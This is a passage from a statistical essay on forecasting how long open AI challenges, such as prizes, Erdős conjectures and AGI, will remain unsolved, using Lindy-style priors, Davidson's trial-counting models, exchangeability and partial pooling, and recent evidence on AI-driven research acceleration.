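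Setting a to 1 is a convention. Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives a challenge that has gone unsolved for T years an even chance of staying unsolved for another T. They wanted a prior that would be the same whether time was measured in months or years. The only density with this property is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the hazard. It is a gamma distribution with a and b both equal to zero, and each observed success adds one to a. An open challenge has no successes, so a stays at zero and the formula absurdly implies that nobody will ever solve it. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success, which makes a equal to 1. Davidson considers anything from half a virtual success to one reasonable. Using half would double every figure in the table's last column.

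The Lindy rule gives the same forecast in months as in years because every year has twelve months. The amount of compute used each year isn't fixed, so measuring a challenge's age in compute instead of years changes the forecast. For a ten-year-old challenge, the chance of a solution in the next year is 9% if the forecaster counts years, 15% if they count researcher-years growing at 11% a year, and 75% if they count compute growing fourfold a year. The rule doesn't determine which of these inputs produces solutions, so the forecaster has to decide.

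### Davidson's forecast on three clocks

Davidson's report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, is the fullest attempt to compare ways of counting trials. It estimates the probability of AGI by 2036, given only the effort since 1956 and the failure to produce AGI by 2020. Laplace's original rule, with one trial per year, gives 20%. Davidson rejects the rule because it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years.

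The alternative starts from a first-trial probability of 1/300 per calendar year, with a preferred range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. Davidson bases this range on four loose comparisons and considers all four fairly weak. One covers 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields set out to reach, with a median completion time of 75 years. With one virtual success, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, which gives a 4% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036.

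For the other two clocks, a trial is a 1% increase in either the field's accumulated researcher-years or the compute used for the largest training run so far. If that input grows exponentially, the number of trials per year is constant.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for AGI by 2036 | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
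| A 1% increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The 8% in the second row comes from counting more trials per year. Davidson treats 4.3% annual growth as normal for a research field, so a field growing at that rate gets the same forecast as before. At 11% growth, each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many trials. The 16 years to 2036 therefore count as about 40, which raises the forecast, but the 64 years of failure count as about 159, which lowers it. The second effect partly offsets the first, so the forecast only doubles.

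On the compute clock, the same trade-off applies over nearly 18 orders of magnitude, from a dollar's worth of computing in 1956 to the training of GPT-3 in 2020. Davidson assumed that compute would grow by about three more orders of magnitude by 2036 in a cautious scenario and six in an aggressive one. Together, the two scenarios gave a central estimate of roughly 10% for the probability of AGI by 2036. Comparisons with the computation in human brains and in evolution raised the estimate to 15%, mainly because they start the count late and so leave out most of the past failures. Combining the three clocks, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, gives 8% overall and a range from 1% to 18%.

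In the report's cautious scenario, the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that, so spending reached this level 13 years early. The report also warned that its near-term forecasts were too high, because the best systems of 2021 were so far from AGI. The correction needed for this is now much smaller. AI systems now do part of the research themselves, which also makes a researcher-year a less stable unit than it was in 2021.

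### Why Davidson's Lindy effect survives

Davidson's model assumes exponential growth in effort, yet its hazard still falls with age. This differs from the result that exponential growth removes the Lindy effect because the two models treat different things as unknown to the forecaster.

In the gamma model, the forecaster knows the shape parameter a but not the chance of success per unit of work. After a long history of failure, each further doubling of total work has a 1 − 2^(−a) chance of bringing a solution, which is one half if a = 1. In Davidson's model, the chance per doubling is unknown, so each doubling that fails is a reason to lower the estimate.

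Suppose a forecaster thinks that a is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1. The chance of a solution in the first doubling is about 28%, the average of 50% and 7%. A challenge with a = 1 has less than a 0.1% chance of surviving ten doublings, while one with a = 0.1 has a 50% chance. If the challenge survives all ten, the forecaster should be almost certain that a = 0.1 and should expect the next doubling to succeed only 7% of the time. Ten doublings take 66 years at 11% annual growth, or five years if compute is the clock and grows fourfold each year.

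So the Lindy effect returns, but on a shorter timescale. Whether it matters depends on how confident a forecaster is about what another doubling of effort will achieve. That may be fairly clear for a task on which scores have risen steadily with compute, so the task's age adds little information. A long run of failed doublings is informative for a conjecture on which nobody has made progress, because the forecaster has little idea what the next doubling will achieve.

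### Diminishing returns

More work doesn't produce progress in proportion. Davidson uses a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which

dA/dt = δ·L·A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. If φ is positive, earlier progress makes later research easier, and if it is negative, ideas get harder to find. For any φ below 1, integrating the equation shows that A is eventually proportional to cumulative researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). With φ = −1, the power is one half, so doubling A requires quadrupling cumulative researcher-years.

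If the chance of solving a challenge depends on the percentage improvement in technology, the long-run hazard with φ = −1 is half of what it is with φ = 0. At 11% growth, the median remaining lifetime is then 13 years instead of 6.6, whatever the challenge's age. Diminishing returns of this kind therefore lower the hazard but don't make it decline over time, provided that effort keeps growing exponentially.

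Effort can't keep growing forever. If yearly effort levels off, total effort grows linearly and the Lindy effect returns. If a = 1 and compute has been growing fourfold each year, the median remaining lifetime is about nine months on the day growth stops and almost eleven years a decade later. It depends on the time since growth stopped, and is the same for a challenge from 1980 as for one from 2020, because nearly all the work on both will have come after growth stopped or just before.

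### Does the effort reach the challenge?

A growing field may also take on more challenges. If the number of open challenges grows as fast as the number of researchers, the work per challenge stays constant and the ordinary Lindy effect still holds. If researchers increase by 11% a year and challenges by 2%, the work per challenge grows by nearly 9% a year, and the long-run median is 8.2 years instead of 6.6.

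Suppose a tenth of the challenges receive nine tenths of the work, so each popular challenge gets 81 times as much as each neglected one. If these shares never change, both kinds of challenge eventually reach the same hazard, a·g. The neglected ones get less work, but their survival is also weaker evidence that they are hard, and the two effects eventually cancel. At 11% growth, though, the neglected challenges reach any given hazard about 42 years after the popular ones.

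The compute used to train an AI model doesn't need to be divided among challenges, because it counts toward every challenge on which somebody later tries the model. Training therefore acts as a calendar effect. Compute spent on a particular attempt counts toward only one challenge, so attempts have to be counted separately for each. Crediting each open problem with all the world's training compute assumes that somebody tries every new model on it.

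Abandoned challenges show most clearly why counting years can mislead. If people worked steadily on a 50-year-old challenge for five years and then dropped it, counting years gives a median of another 50 years to a solution. Counting work, with a = 1 and b negligible, gives a median of five more years at the old pace once somebody resumes work, or six months at ten times that pace. Feng and colleagues found something similar when they concluded that the Erdős problems their agent resolved had been more obscure than difficult.

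Still, researchers usually have a reason to stop. If they stopped because they found that no known method could work, five years of effort understates the difficulty. Unrecorded failures also lead to underestimating it. The main practical argument for continuing to count years is that dates are public and effort mostly isn't.

### How fast is research effort growing now?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

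The estimate rests on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the index's growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times its previous pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

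Some acceleration was visible from outside before then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

METR's figure measures how fast models improve, and the effort behind that improvement must have grown by more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling in the pace of overall progress. Larger training runs also contribute to progress, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra arrives at a very uncertain estimate of about ten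 times. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve.

Other estimates are lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from the same figure that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though some colleagues dispute this.

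Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would also buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress through labour alone takes three and a half times as much labour, but if compute grows too, doubling both is enough. On this account, AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration.

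The dispute matters for anyone who counts researcher-years. In 2026, a researcher-year at Anthropic may have contained twice as much work as an earlier one, or ten times as much. The table shows how such a jump would affect an old challenge if effort grew by 11% a year before and after it, again with a = 1.

| Jump in yearly effort | Hazard just after the jump | Median remaining lifetime just after the jump | Hazard five years later |
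|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% a year | 6.6 years | 10% a year |
| Twofold | 21% | 3.9 years | 15% |
| Tenfold | 104% | 11 months | 22% |

A single jump produces a burst of solutions that fades as the extra work accumulates and the remaining challenges prove to be hard. Only a lasting rise in the growth rate would keep the hazard high. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra adds that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, because easy ideas run out faster. Neither point settles whether 2026 was a jump or the start of faster growth, and for old challenges this matters more than the exact size of the jump.

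### More work or better models?

All these calculations assume that doubling the work doubles the chance of a solution, but the Erdős problems suggest otherwise. AI's solution rate on them rose more than tenfold within 2026, while METR estimates that the pace of progress only about doubled from the previous period. Extra attempts by the same model often achieved nothing. For example, GPT-6 Astra failed all 172 times on 56 of the problems.

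A threshold would explain this better. Suppose each challenge needs a certain level of capability, below which attempts almost always fail and above which they soon succeed. The hazard then depends on how many challenges are just beyond the best current model's capability. If many of them need about the same level, they will be solved at about the same time once a new model reaches it, even if capability is rising smoothly.

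The relevant measure of a challenge's survival would then be capability progress rather than calendar time, and METR's figures make it fairly easy to convert one into the other. A challenge that needs as much further progress as Anthropic made in the 19 months between March 2024 and October 2025 would take ten months at 1.9 times the earlier pace, or between about seven and seventeen months across METR's alternative analyses. It is harder to know how much progress a challenge needs. From its age we can infer only that every model so far has fallen short, or that nobody has tried the best one.

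## Are past challenges alike enough to form a sample?

Every hazard estimate for an open challenge comes from other challenges. The estimate of 4.5% a year for prizes pools a chess match, a desert race and a contest over film ratings as if they were the same kind of thing, and Hisano and Sornette's estimate of 1% does the same with 144 conjectures. In the 1930s, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti worked out how alike cases must be for past ones to be used to predict the next. His condition depends more on what the forecaster knows about the challenges than on the challenges themselves.

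### What exchangeability requires

Cases are *exchangeable* for a forecaster if swapping their labels would leave all of the forecaster's probabilities unchanged. Let Xᵢ be 1 if somebody solves challenge i within three years of its start, and 0 if nobody does. Then for every reordering σ of the labels,

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = x_σ(1), …, Xₙ = x_σ(n))

For three challenges, "solved, solved, open" is exactly as probable as "open, solved, solved". Only the number of solutions matters.

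*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) uses the example of an urn, much like Laplace's, with an unknown mix of two colours. The order of the draws carries no information about the mix, so the draws are exchangeable. De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless sequence exchangeable must reason as if all the cases shared one unknown rate and were independent given that rate. This result allows a forecaster to estimate a rate from past cases and apply it to the next one.

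Nine of the thirteen AI prizes have a known outcome at age three. Entrants had won four by then, and five were still open. If every win rate was equally likely at the start, as Laplace assumed, the chance that somebody wins the next prize within three years is (4 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 45%. (The Kaplan-Meier curve, which also uses the four prizes that dropped out before age three, gives 40%.) If somebody wins the next prize in that time, the chance for the one after it rises to 6/12, or 50%.

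If the outcomes were independent, the forecast would have stayed the same, because earlier outcomes would give no information about later ones. The forecast can change even if the prizes don't affect each other, because each outcome is evidence about the rate they share.

Challenges don't have to be equally difficult to be exchangeable either. Half of the earlier group of 1,000 challenges were easy and half were hard, but all 1,000 were exchangeable for an observer who couldn't tell which were which. If somebody labels the hard ones, the group is no longer exchangeable for that observer, even though the challenges haven't changed.

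A forecaster can't assume exchangeability just because they know nothing. In *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, Huttegger (2016) contrasts de Finetti with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who at first thought reason required anyone without evidence about order to assume exchangeability. For de Finetti, exchangeability was a personal judgement that presupposes knowledge of the situation, and someone who uses the resulting formula while rejecting that judgement is inconsistent.

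People who forecast AI challenges usually know the start dates, and that alone can mean the challenges aren't exchangeable. Suppose people solved the two newest of four challenges within three years, but not the two oldest. If AI is improving, the next challenge is more likely to be solved within three years than if the same four results had come in the opposite order.

### One conjecture in three classes

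The sunflower conjecture of 1960, which was still open on 1 September 2026, concerns how many sets a collection can contain before several of them must overlap in one common core. It belongs to three groups of problems: mathematical conjectures, problems for which Erdős offered money, and the 68 questions in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark. A forecaster could therefore have used the hazard rate of any of these groups.

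| Class | Hazard | Chance of a solution within a year | Median remaining lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical conjectures | 1% a year | 1% | 69 years |
| Prizes and competitions | 4.5% a year | 4.4% | 15 years |
| Questions in the Erdős benchmark | 90% a year | 59% | 9 months |

The last hazard comes from August 2026, when GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68. It is 90 times the first.

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025), adapting a definition from Alan Hájek (2007), say the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes with different rates and neither class contains the other. An old remedy is to choose the narrowest class with reliable data, but narrower classes contain fewer cases. A class of challenges identical to the sunflower conjecture in every respect would contain only that conjecture.

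Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem becomes easier when a forecaster makes many predictions. If two models often disagree, the cases where they disagree can show that at least one is wrong. On 1 September, 63 of the benchmark's conjectures were open. The three hazards predicted about 0.1, 0.4 and 8 solutions over the next 58 days, and there were 12. The benchmark hazard, which predicted 8, was clearly the best of the three for the group. No result for the sunflower conjecture alone could have shown this so clearly, because it could have stayed open for another two months under all three hazards.

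The best class for the group may still fit a particular member poorly. For example, Epoch AI notes that the label "Erdős problem" suggests uniformity, as "Millennium Prize Problem" does, but many Erdős problems never attracted much attention while others became central to whole subfields. Tao has said their difficulty varies by "several orders of magnitude", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*.

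Bloom, who runs the website that collects the Erdős problems, has criticised their use as a benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom say the problems differ hugely in importance and in how much work people had already put into them. Mathematicians had forgotten many of the problems AI solved until the website revived them, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of known techniques. But AI also solved problems 90, 146 and 183, each of which had been the subject of numerous papers. Two Erdős problems can be equally old even though dozens of people have failed at one and nobody has seriously tried the other, so a forecaster who knows this shouldn't treat them as exchangeable.

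Bloom chose the 68 conjectures partly to remove obscure cases, but research-level problems still vary widely. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes a trial by the First Proof project in which four AI systems attempted ten research problems whose solutions nobody had posted online. Referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten (70%). GPT-6 Astra, a later model, solved two of Bloom's 68 (3%) in its official run. Both sets were fixed in advance, so neither result depends on which successes people chose to announce. Part of the gap comes from the rules, since Bloom's problems required a proof in Lean and First Proof counted a success by any of the four systems. The First Proof problems were also known to have short proofs.

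Pooling different kinds of success is even riskier. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a benchmark score and a claim to have solved an open research problem are different achievements, not two levels on one scale. Short benchmark lifetimes are therefore weak evidence that conjectures will have short lifetimes too.

### How lists of challenges mislead

Even a well-chosen class can give the wrong hazard if its list of members is incomplete. People remember solved challenges better than abandoned ones, which makes lifetimes look too short. Someone who compiled the prize table from memory might well leave out the unclaimed Loebner and Ing prizes. Without them, the estimated hazard rises from 4.5% to 7.5% a year and the estimated median lifetime falls from 15 years to 9.

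Attempts are also reported selectively. Tao writes that AI's successes get announced and its failures don't. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports on a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that includes the failures. The database put the success rate of AI attempts on Erdős problems at one or two percent, with most of the successes on easier problems.

Adamczewski and Bloom list five shortcomings of the public evidence. They take four from Tao's lecture and add a fifth, the lack of comparisons between models on the same problems. These shortcomings don't all distort lifetimes in the same direction.

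| What is missing from the record | How this distorts the record | Estimated lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | The success rate looks too high | Too short |
| Number of attempts and computing cost | A solution that took 1,000 runs looks as easy as one that took a single run | Too short |
| Help from mathematicians | A joint solution counts as the machine's own | Too short |
| Earlier solutions in the literature | Years after a forgotten solution count as years of resistance | Too long |
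| Results of older models on the same problem | The recorded date may be later than the first date a model could have solved it | Too long |

Fame also makes lifetimes look too long, because problems tend to become famous only after they have been open for a long time. Suppose equal numbers of challenges last 2 years and 20 years, so the average lifetime is 11 years. A list of everything open on a given day will contain ten long-lived challenges for every short-lived one, and the average lifetime on that list will be 18.4 years. The tendency to forget failures biases lifetimes in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

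The people who declare challenges introduce another bias by how they choose among the tasks that current systems fail. Every challenge has to start unsolved, but how long it lasts depends on how badly systems fail it at the start. Suppose AI advances by one level a year and the tasks still beyond it need between 0 and 30 more levels, spread evenly. They will take 15 years on average. If critics pick only tasks that today's systems fail by three levels or less, their challenges will last 1.5 years on average.

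Benchmark creators who aim for a low but non-zero starting score choose tasks near the limit of current ability. A sample of such challenges greatly underestimates how long the whole range of tasks that machines can't do will stay unsolved. It may still be a good guide to the next challenge, if critics choose that challenge in the same way. A critic who picks a task because it seems permanently out of reach creates the opposite bias.

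### When one release solves many challenges

GPT-6 Astra accounted for five of the 17 solutions to the Erdős conjectures. Epoch AI credits many of the others to OpenAI's October release, which OpenAI attributes to a single internal model. Such a *common shock* affects many challenges at once, so the solutions are not independent evidence about the hazard.

The loss of information is easy to calculate. If shocks arrive at random and shock i solves mᵢ conjectures, the relative standard error of the estimated hazard is roughly

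√(Σmᵢ²) / Σmᵢ

For 17 solutions that arrive separately, the error is √17/17, or 24%. If they arrive in two batches, one of 5 and one of 12, it is √(25 + 144)/17 = 13/17, or 76%. The inverse square of the error gives the equivalent number of separate solutions, which is 1.7 for the two batches.

This assumes that the October release was responsible for all 12 later solutions. If it was responsible for only six and the other six came separately, the 17 would count as about four independent cases.

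The estimated hazard, measured from 1 August, was 1.2 a year. Counting the 17 solutions as separate events gives a 95% range of 0.7 to 1.9. Counting them as two shocks widens the range to about 0.14 to 4.3, even assuming that every shock solves as many conjectures as these two did on average. The lower limit is 14 times Hisano and Sornette's 1%, so there is still evidence that the hazard rose, but the size of the rise is very uncertain.

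Some solutions also depend on each other logically. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have fractional solutions. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's proof about this problem relies on two other new results from the same release. If either were wrong, the proof would fail. Bloom tried to avoid such links by choosing conjectures that don't immediately imply one another. But seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that one new insight could settle all seven, though they would find this very surprising.

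Failures come in clusters as well. If nobody solved any of the 63 open conjectures in September, the reason may be only that nobody tried a stronger model on them that month. Counting those failures as 63 separate signs of difficulty would be a mistake.

Two mathematicians who advised on a related benchmark of open problems expect this pattern to continue. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Bloom predicts a batch of solutions after each new model, then long periods of inactivity. Daniel Litt expects a burst of mostly easy solutions over the coming months and years, and then a lull. If they are right, a hazard measured during a burst will be too high for the months that follow, and measuring during a lull will underestimate the hazard after the next release.

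### Grouping and partial pooling

One fix is to assume exchangeability only within groups, which statisticians call *partial exchangeability*. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) gives the example of exam results, where students may be exchangeable within a school but not between schools. De Finetti thought this was the normal situation, and *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021) quotes his remark that full exchangeability is only "a limiting case".

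Groups can also be related without being the same. Huttegger describes two coins that look similar. Tosses of one are some evidence about the other, but they matter less once the second coin has a long record of its own. *The semi-hierarchical Dirichlet Process and its application to clustering homogeneous distributions* (2020) places such cases on a range from identical groups to independent ones.

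*Partial pooling* puts this into practice by moving each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moving it furthest where the group has little data. The gamma prior provides a simple version. If a group has had d solutions in E years of exposure, its estimated hazard is

(a + d)/(b + E)

With a = 1 and b = 22 years, the prior's hazard is 1/22, close to the 4.5% for all the prizes. The table sorts eleven of the thirteen prizes by subject and leaves out the Netflix Prize and RoboCup, which would each form a group of one.

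| Group | Solutions | Years of exposure | Hazard from the group alone | With partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2 | 4.1 | 49% a year | 11.5% a year |
| ARC puzzles | 1 | 2.8 | 36% | 8.1% |
| Board games | 1 | 32 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Mathematics contests | 0 | 8.7 | 0% | 3.3% |
| Language | 0 | 31 | 0% | 1.9% |

Separate estimates for each group are unusable here because they imply that nobody will ever win a mathematics or language prize, and that driving challenges typically last less than a year and a half. Partial pooling gives believable figures for every group.

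The value of b, which controls how strongly data from one group affect the estimates for the others, is a guess. A very large b treats all prizes as alike, and b = 0 treats the groups as unrelated. With enough data, an analyst could estimate b from how much the groups differ, but five solutions are too few. The choice of groups is also debatable, since the ARC puzzles and the mathematics contests could both count as tests of reasoning.

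### Adjusting for known and hidden differences

A *Cox model*, named after the statistician David Cox, adjusts for measured differences between challenges instead of splitting them into groups. Its hazard is

h(t) = h₀(t) · e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that can change with age in any way, and x describes the challenge. For example, x could be 1 if a program can check solutions automatically and 0 if people have to judge them or play against the machine. Automatic checking might raise the hazard because developers can train and test against the criterion as often as they like. The *hazard ratio*, θ = e^β, is the hazard when x = 1 divided by the hazard at the same age when x = 0.

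To estimate θ, the method looks at each age at which a solution occurred and asks which of the open challenges was solved. When a team won the Urban Challenge at 1.5 years, 11 prizes were open. A program could check four of them: ARC-AGI-2, the Winograd challenge, the Netflix Prize, and the IMO Grand Challenge with its Lean proofs. The probability that the solved one would be the Urban Challenge, which is not in this group, was 1/(7 + 4θ). The baseline hazard cancels out because all 11 share it at that age. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities for all five solutions gives

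θ² / [3(7 + 4θ)(6 + 4θ)(6 + 2θ)(4 + 2θ)]

This is largest when θ is about 2, so automatically checkable prizes seem to have about twice the hazard of the others. But the 95% range runs from 0.3 to 14, which includes a large effect in either direction. If the AIMO Prize also counted as checkable, the estimate would fall to 1.4. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten solutions for each characteristic in the model, and the prize table has too few for even one.

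Some differences in difficulty are invisible until people have worked on a challenge. An analyst can represent them by multiplying each challenge's hazard by an unknown factor z, called a *frailty*, which averages 1 across challenges. The frailty accounts for easy challenges tending to be solved first, though lifetimes alone often can't confirm that this sorting occurred.

Challenges can also share a frailty. If all challenges that people try with the same model have the same z, then z represents a common shock, and the clustering of solutions shows how much z varies between models. Estimating this variation requires data on many model releases, but two models may account for all 17 solutions to the Erdős conjectures.

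### Why use a rough sample at all?

In 2020, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy argued that computers should surpass people at proving theorems by 2030, because they had surpassed them at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that listeners took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, but the forecast now looks too cautious.

This success is less impressive than it sounds, because people retell a two-point forecast when it comes true and forget the many that fail. But the listeners who laughed didn't have a better sample. Someone who rejects all past cases as too different still has to give a number, and will probably base it on a few remembered examples. An explicit list at least lets others see which cases are missing and correct for them.

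Even a small sample can greatly narrow the range of plausible hazards. Before seeing any data, a forecaster might put the hazard for a new prize anywhere from 0.1% to 100% a year, a thousandfold range. The five solutions in the prize table narrow this to between 1.5% and 10.6%, a sevenfold range.

The narrow range may belong to the wrong class. Anyone who had applied it to the Erdős benchmark would have been confident and wrong, because the hazard there was around 100% a year. For an unfamiliar kind of challenge, the differences between classes matter more than the uncertainty within any one of them. The three hazards for the sunflower conjecture have a geometric mean of about 7% a year and typically differ from it by a factor of ten. If the hazard for a new kind of challenge varied as much, it would probably be between about 0.7% and 75% a year, giving a median lifetime of between one and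 about 90 years.

Three classes, chosen because they differed, give only a crude idea of that spread. Still, on a logarithmic scale, a median lifetime of one month or a thousand years would be about twice as far from the centre of that range as its limits are. A forecaster who expects either should have evidence specific to the challenge.

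## How much should age count in a forecast for one challenge?

Hazard rates from other challenges leave a wide range of possible forecasts for any single challenge, so a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give that challenge's own age. The forecaster can test different rules for weighting age by picking a past date, working out what each rule would have predicted then, and comparing the predictions with what happened.

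### Three rules on 1 January 2016

Three of the thirteen prizes and competitions were open on 1 January 2016: the Winograd Schema Challenge, the Loebner grand prize and RoboCup's football goal. The Ing prize for Go had lapsed in 2000, but nobody had yet announced a program that could beat a professional without a head start. Go therefore also counts as open if we track tasks instead of prizes.

For a challenge of age t, Gott's rule gives a 10/(t + 10) chance of a solution within ten years. By the start of 2016, the prizes had produced four solutions in 84.4 years of exposure, so the constant hazard is 4.7% a year and the ten-year chance is 38%. The third rule measures age in cumulative effort. If the work done per year grows by 11% annually, the total after t years is proportional to 1.11^t − 1, and the chance of a solution within ten years is

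1 − (1.11^t − 1)/(1.11^(t+10) − 1)

The 11% comes from Davidson's 2021 report, so this rule benefits slightly from hindsight. For challenges with only a start year, the ages below count from the middle of that year.

| Challenge | Age | Gott's rule | Constant hazard | Cumulative effort | Solved by 1 January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 1.5 years | 87% | 38% | 93% | Prize withdrawn in 2016, task solved in 2019 |
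| RoboCup goal | 18.5 years | 35% | 38% | 68% | No |
| Loebner grand prize | 25.5 years | 28% | 38% | 66% | No, prize ended in 2019 |
| Go | 30.5 years | 25% | 38% | 66% | Task solved in 2016 |

Language models scored above 90% on a standard published set of Winograd questions in 2019, but not under the rules of the Winograd contest, which had ended by then. Nobody has met Loebner's criterion, but that contest last ran in 2019.

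The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

| Rule | Three prizes | Four tasks | Tasks without Winograd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Constant hazard | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Cumulative effort | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
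| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The constant hazard does best on prizes and worst on tasks. Gott's rule does best on tasks, but only because of the Winograd schemas. It gave them an 87% chance of being solved within ten years because they were 18 months old, and it would have given any challenge of that age the same chance. Seven of the challenges in the table, if Go counts as a task, reached 18 months unsolved by the start of 2016. Three of them were solved within ten years of reaching that age: the desert race, the Netflix Prize and the Winograd schemas. If 87% were the right figure for each of the seven, the chance of three or fewer being solved would be less than 1%.

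The original test can't settle which rule is best. The result for the four tasks had a probability of 10% under Gott's rule, 6.5% under cumulative effort and 5.5% under the constant hazard, so the highest probability is less than twice the lowest. Most of the apparent evidence against cumulative effort from the three unclaimed prizes comes from the Winograd prize, which its sponsor withdrew seven months into the decade. Under cumulative effort, the result for all three prizes had a probability of less than 1%, but for Loebner and RoboCup alone the probability was 11%.

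For an old challenge, Gott's rule gives a forecast of about 35%, and the cumulative-effort model gives about 68%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of one over the other would typically take results from about 13 independent challenges. It would take more if a single advance, such as a new kind of language model, could solve several at once.

### Forecasts from a challenge's own scores

In 2016, anyone who followed computer Go had better evidence for a forecast than the age of the challenge. The best program of 2000 lost to young amateurs even with a head start of nine stones. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat a professional with a head start of four. At that pace, about five stones in thirteen years, programs would need another ten years to make up the last four stones and would draw level around 2023. That forecast was seven years too late, but it made a solution by 2026 more likely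 than not, while Gott's rule put the chance at one in four.

More recent forecasts based on trends have also tended to underestimate progress. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) checked 18 months of AI forecasts against results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

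Some of Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. His forecast for how long a task AI agents can complete with 80% reliability did better. He expected six hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October. Most forecasters had expected three hours, which models passed in April.

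Todd gives two reasons for the misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often put his forecast halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Another group of forecasters did much better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates 421 people's survey forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. They knew the best AI scores at the time and predicted the next year's.

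| Benchmark | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 40. The largest error was on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that some participants failed to extend the existing trend, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. The participants weren't typical, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

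The same people were worse at predicting whether AI would cross a stated threshold. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings went up. These forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are a very small sample, but forecasting when a challenge will end also means predicting when something will cross a threshold.

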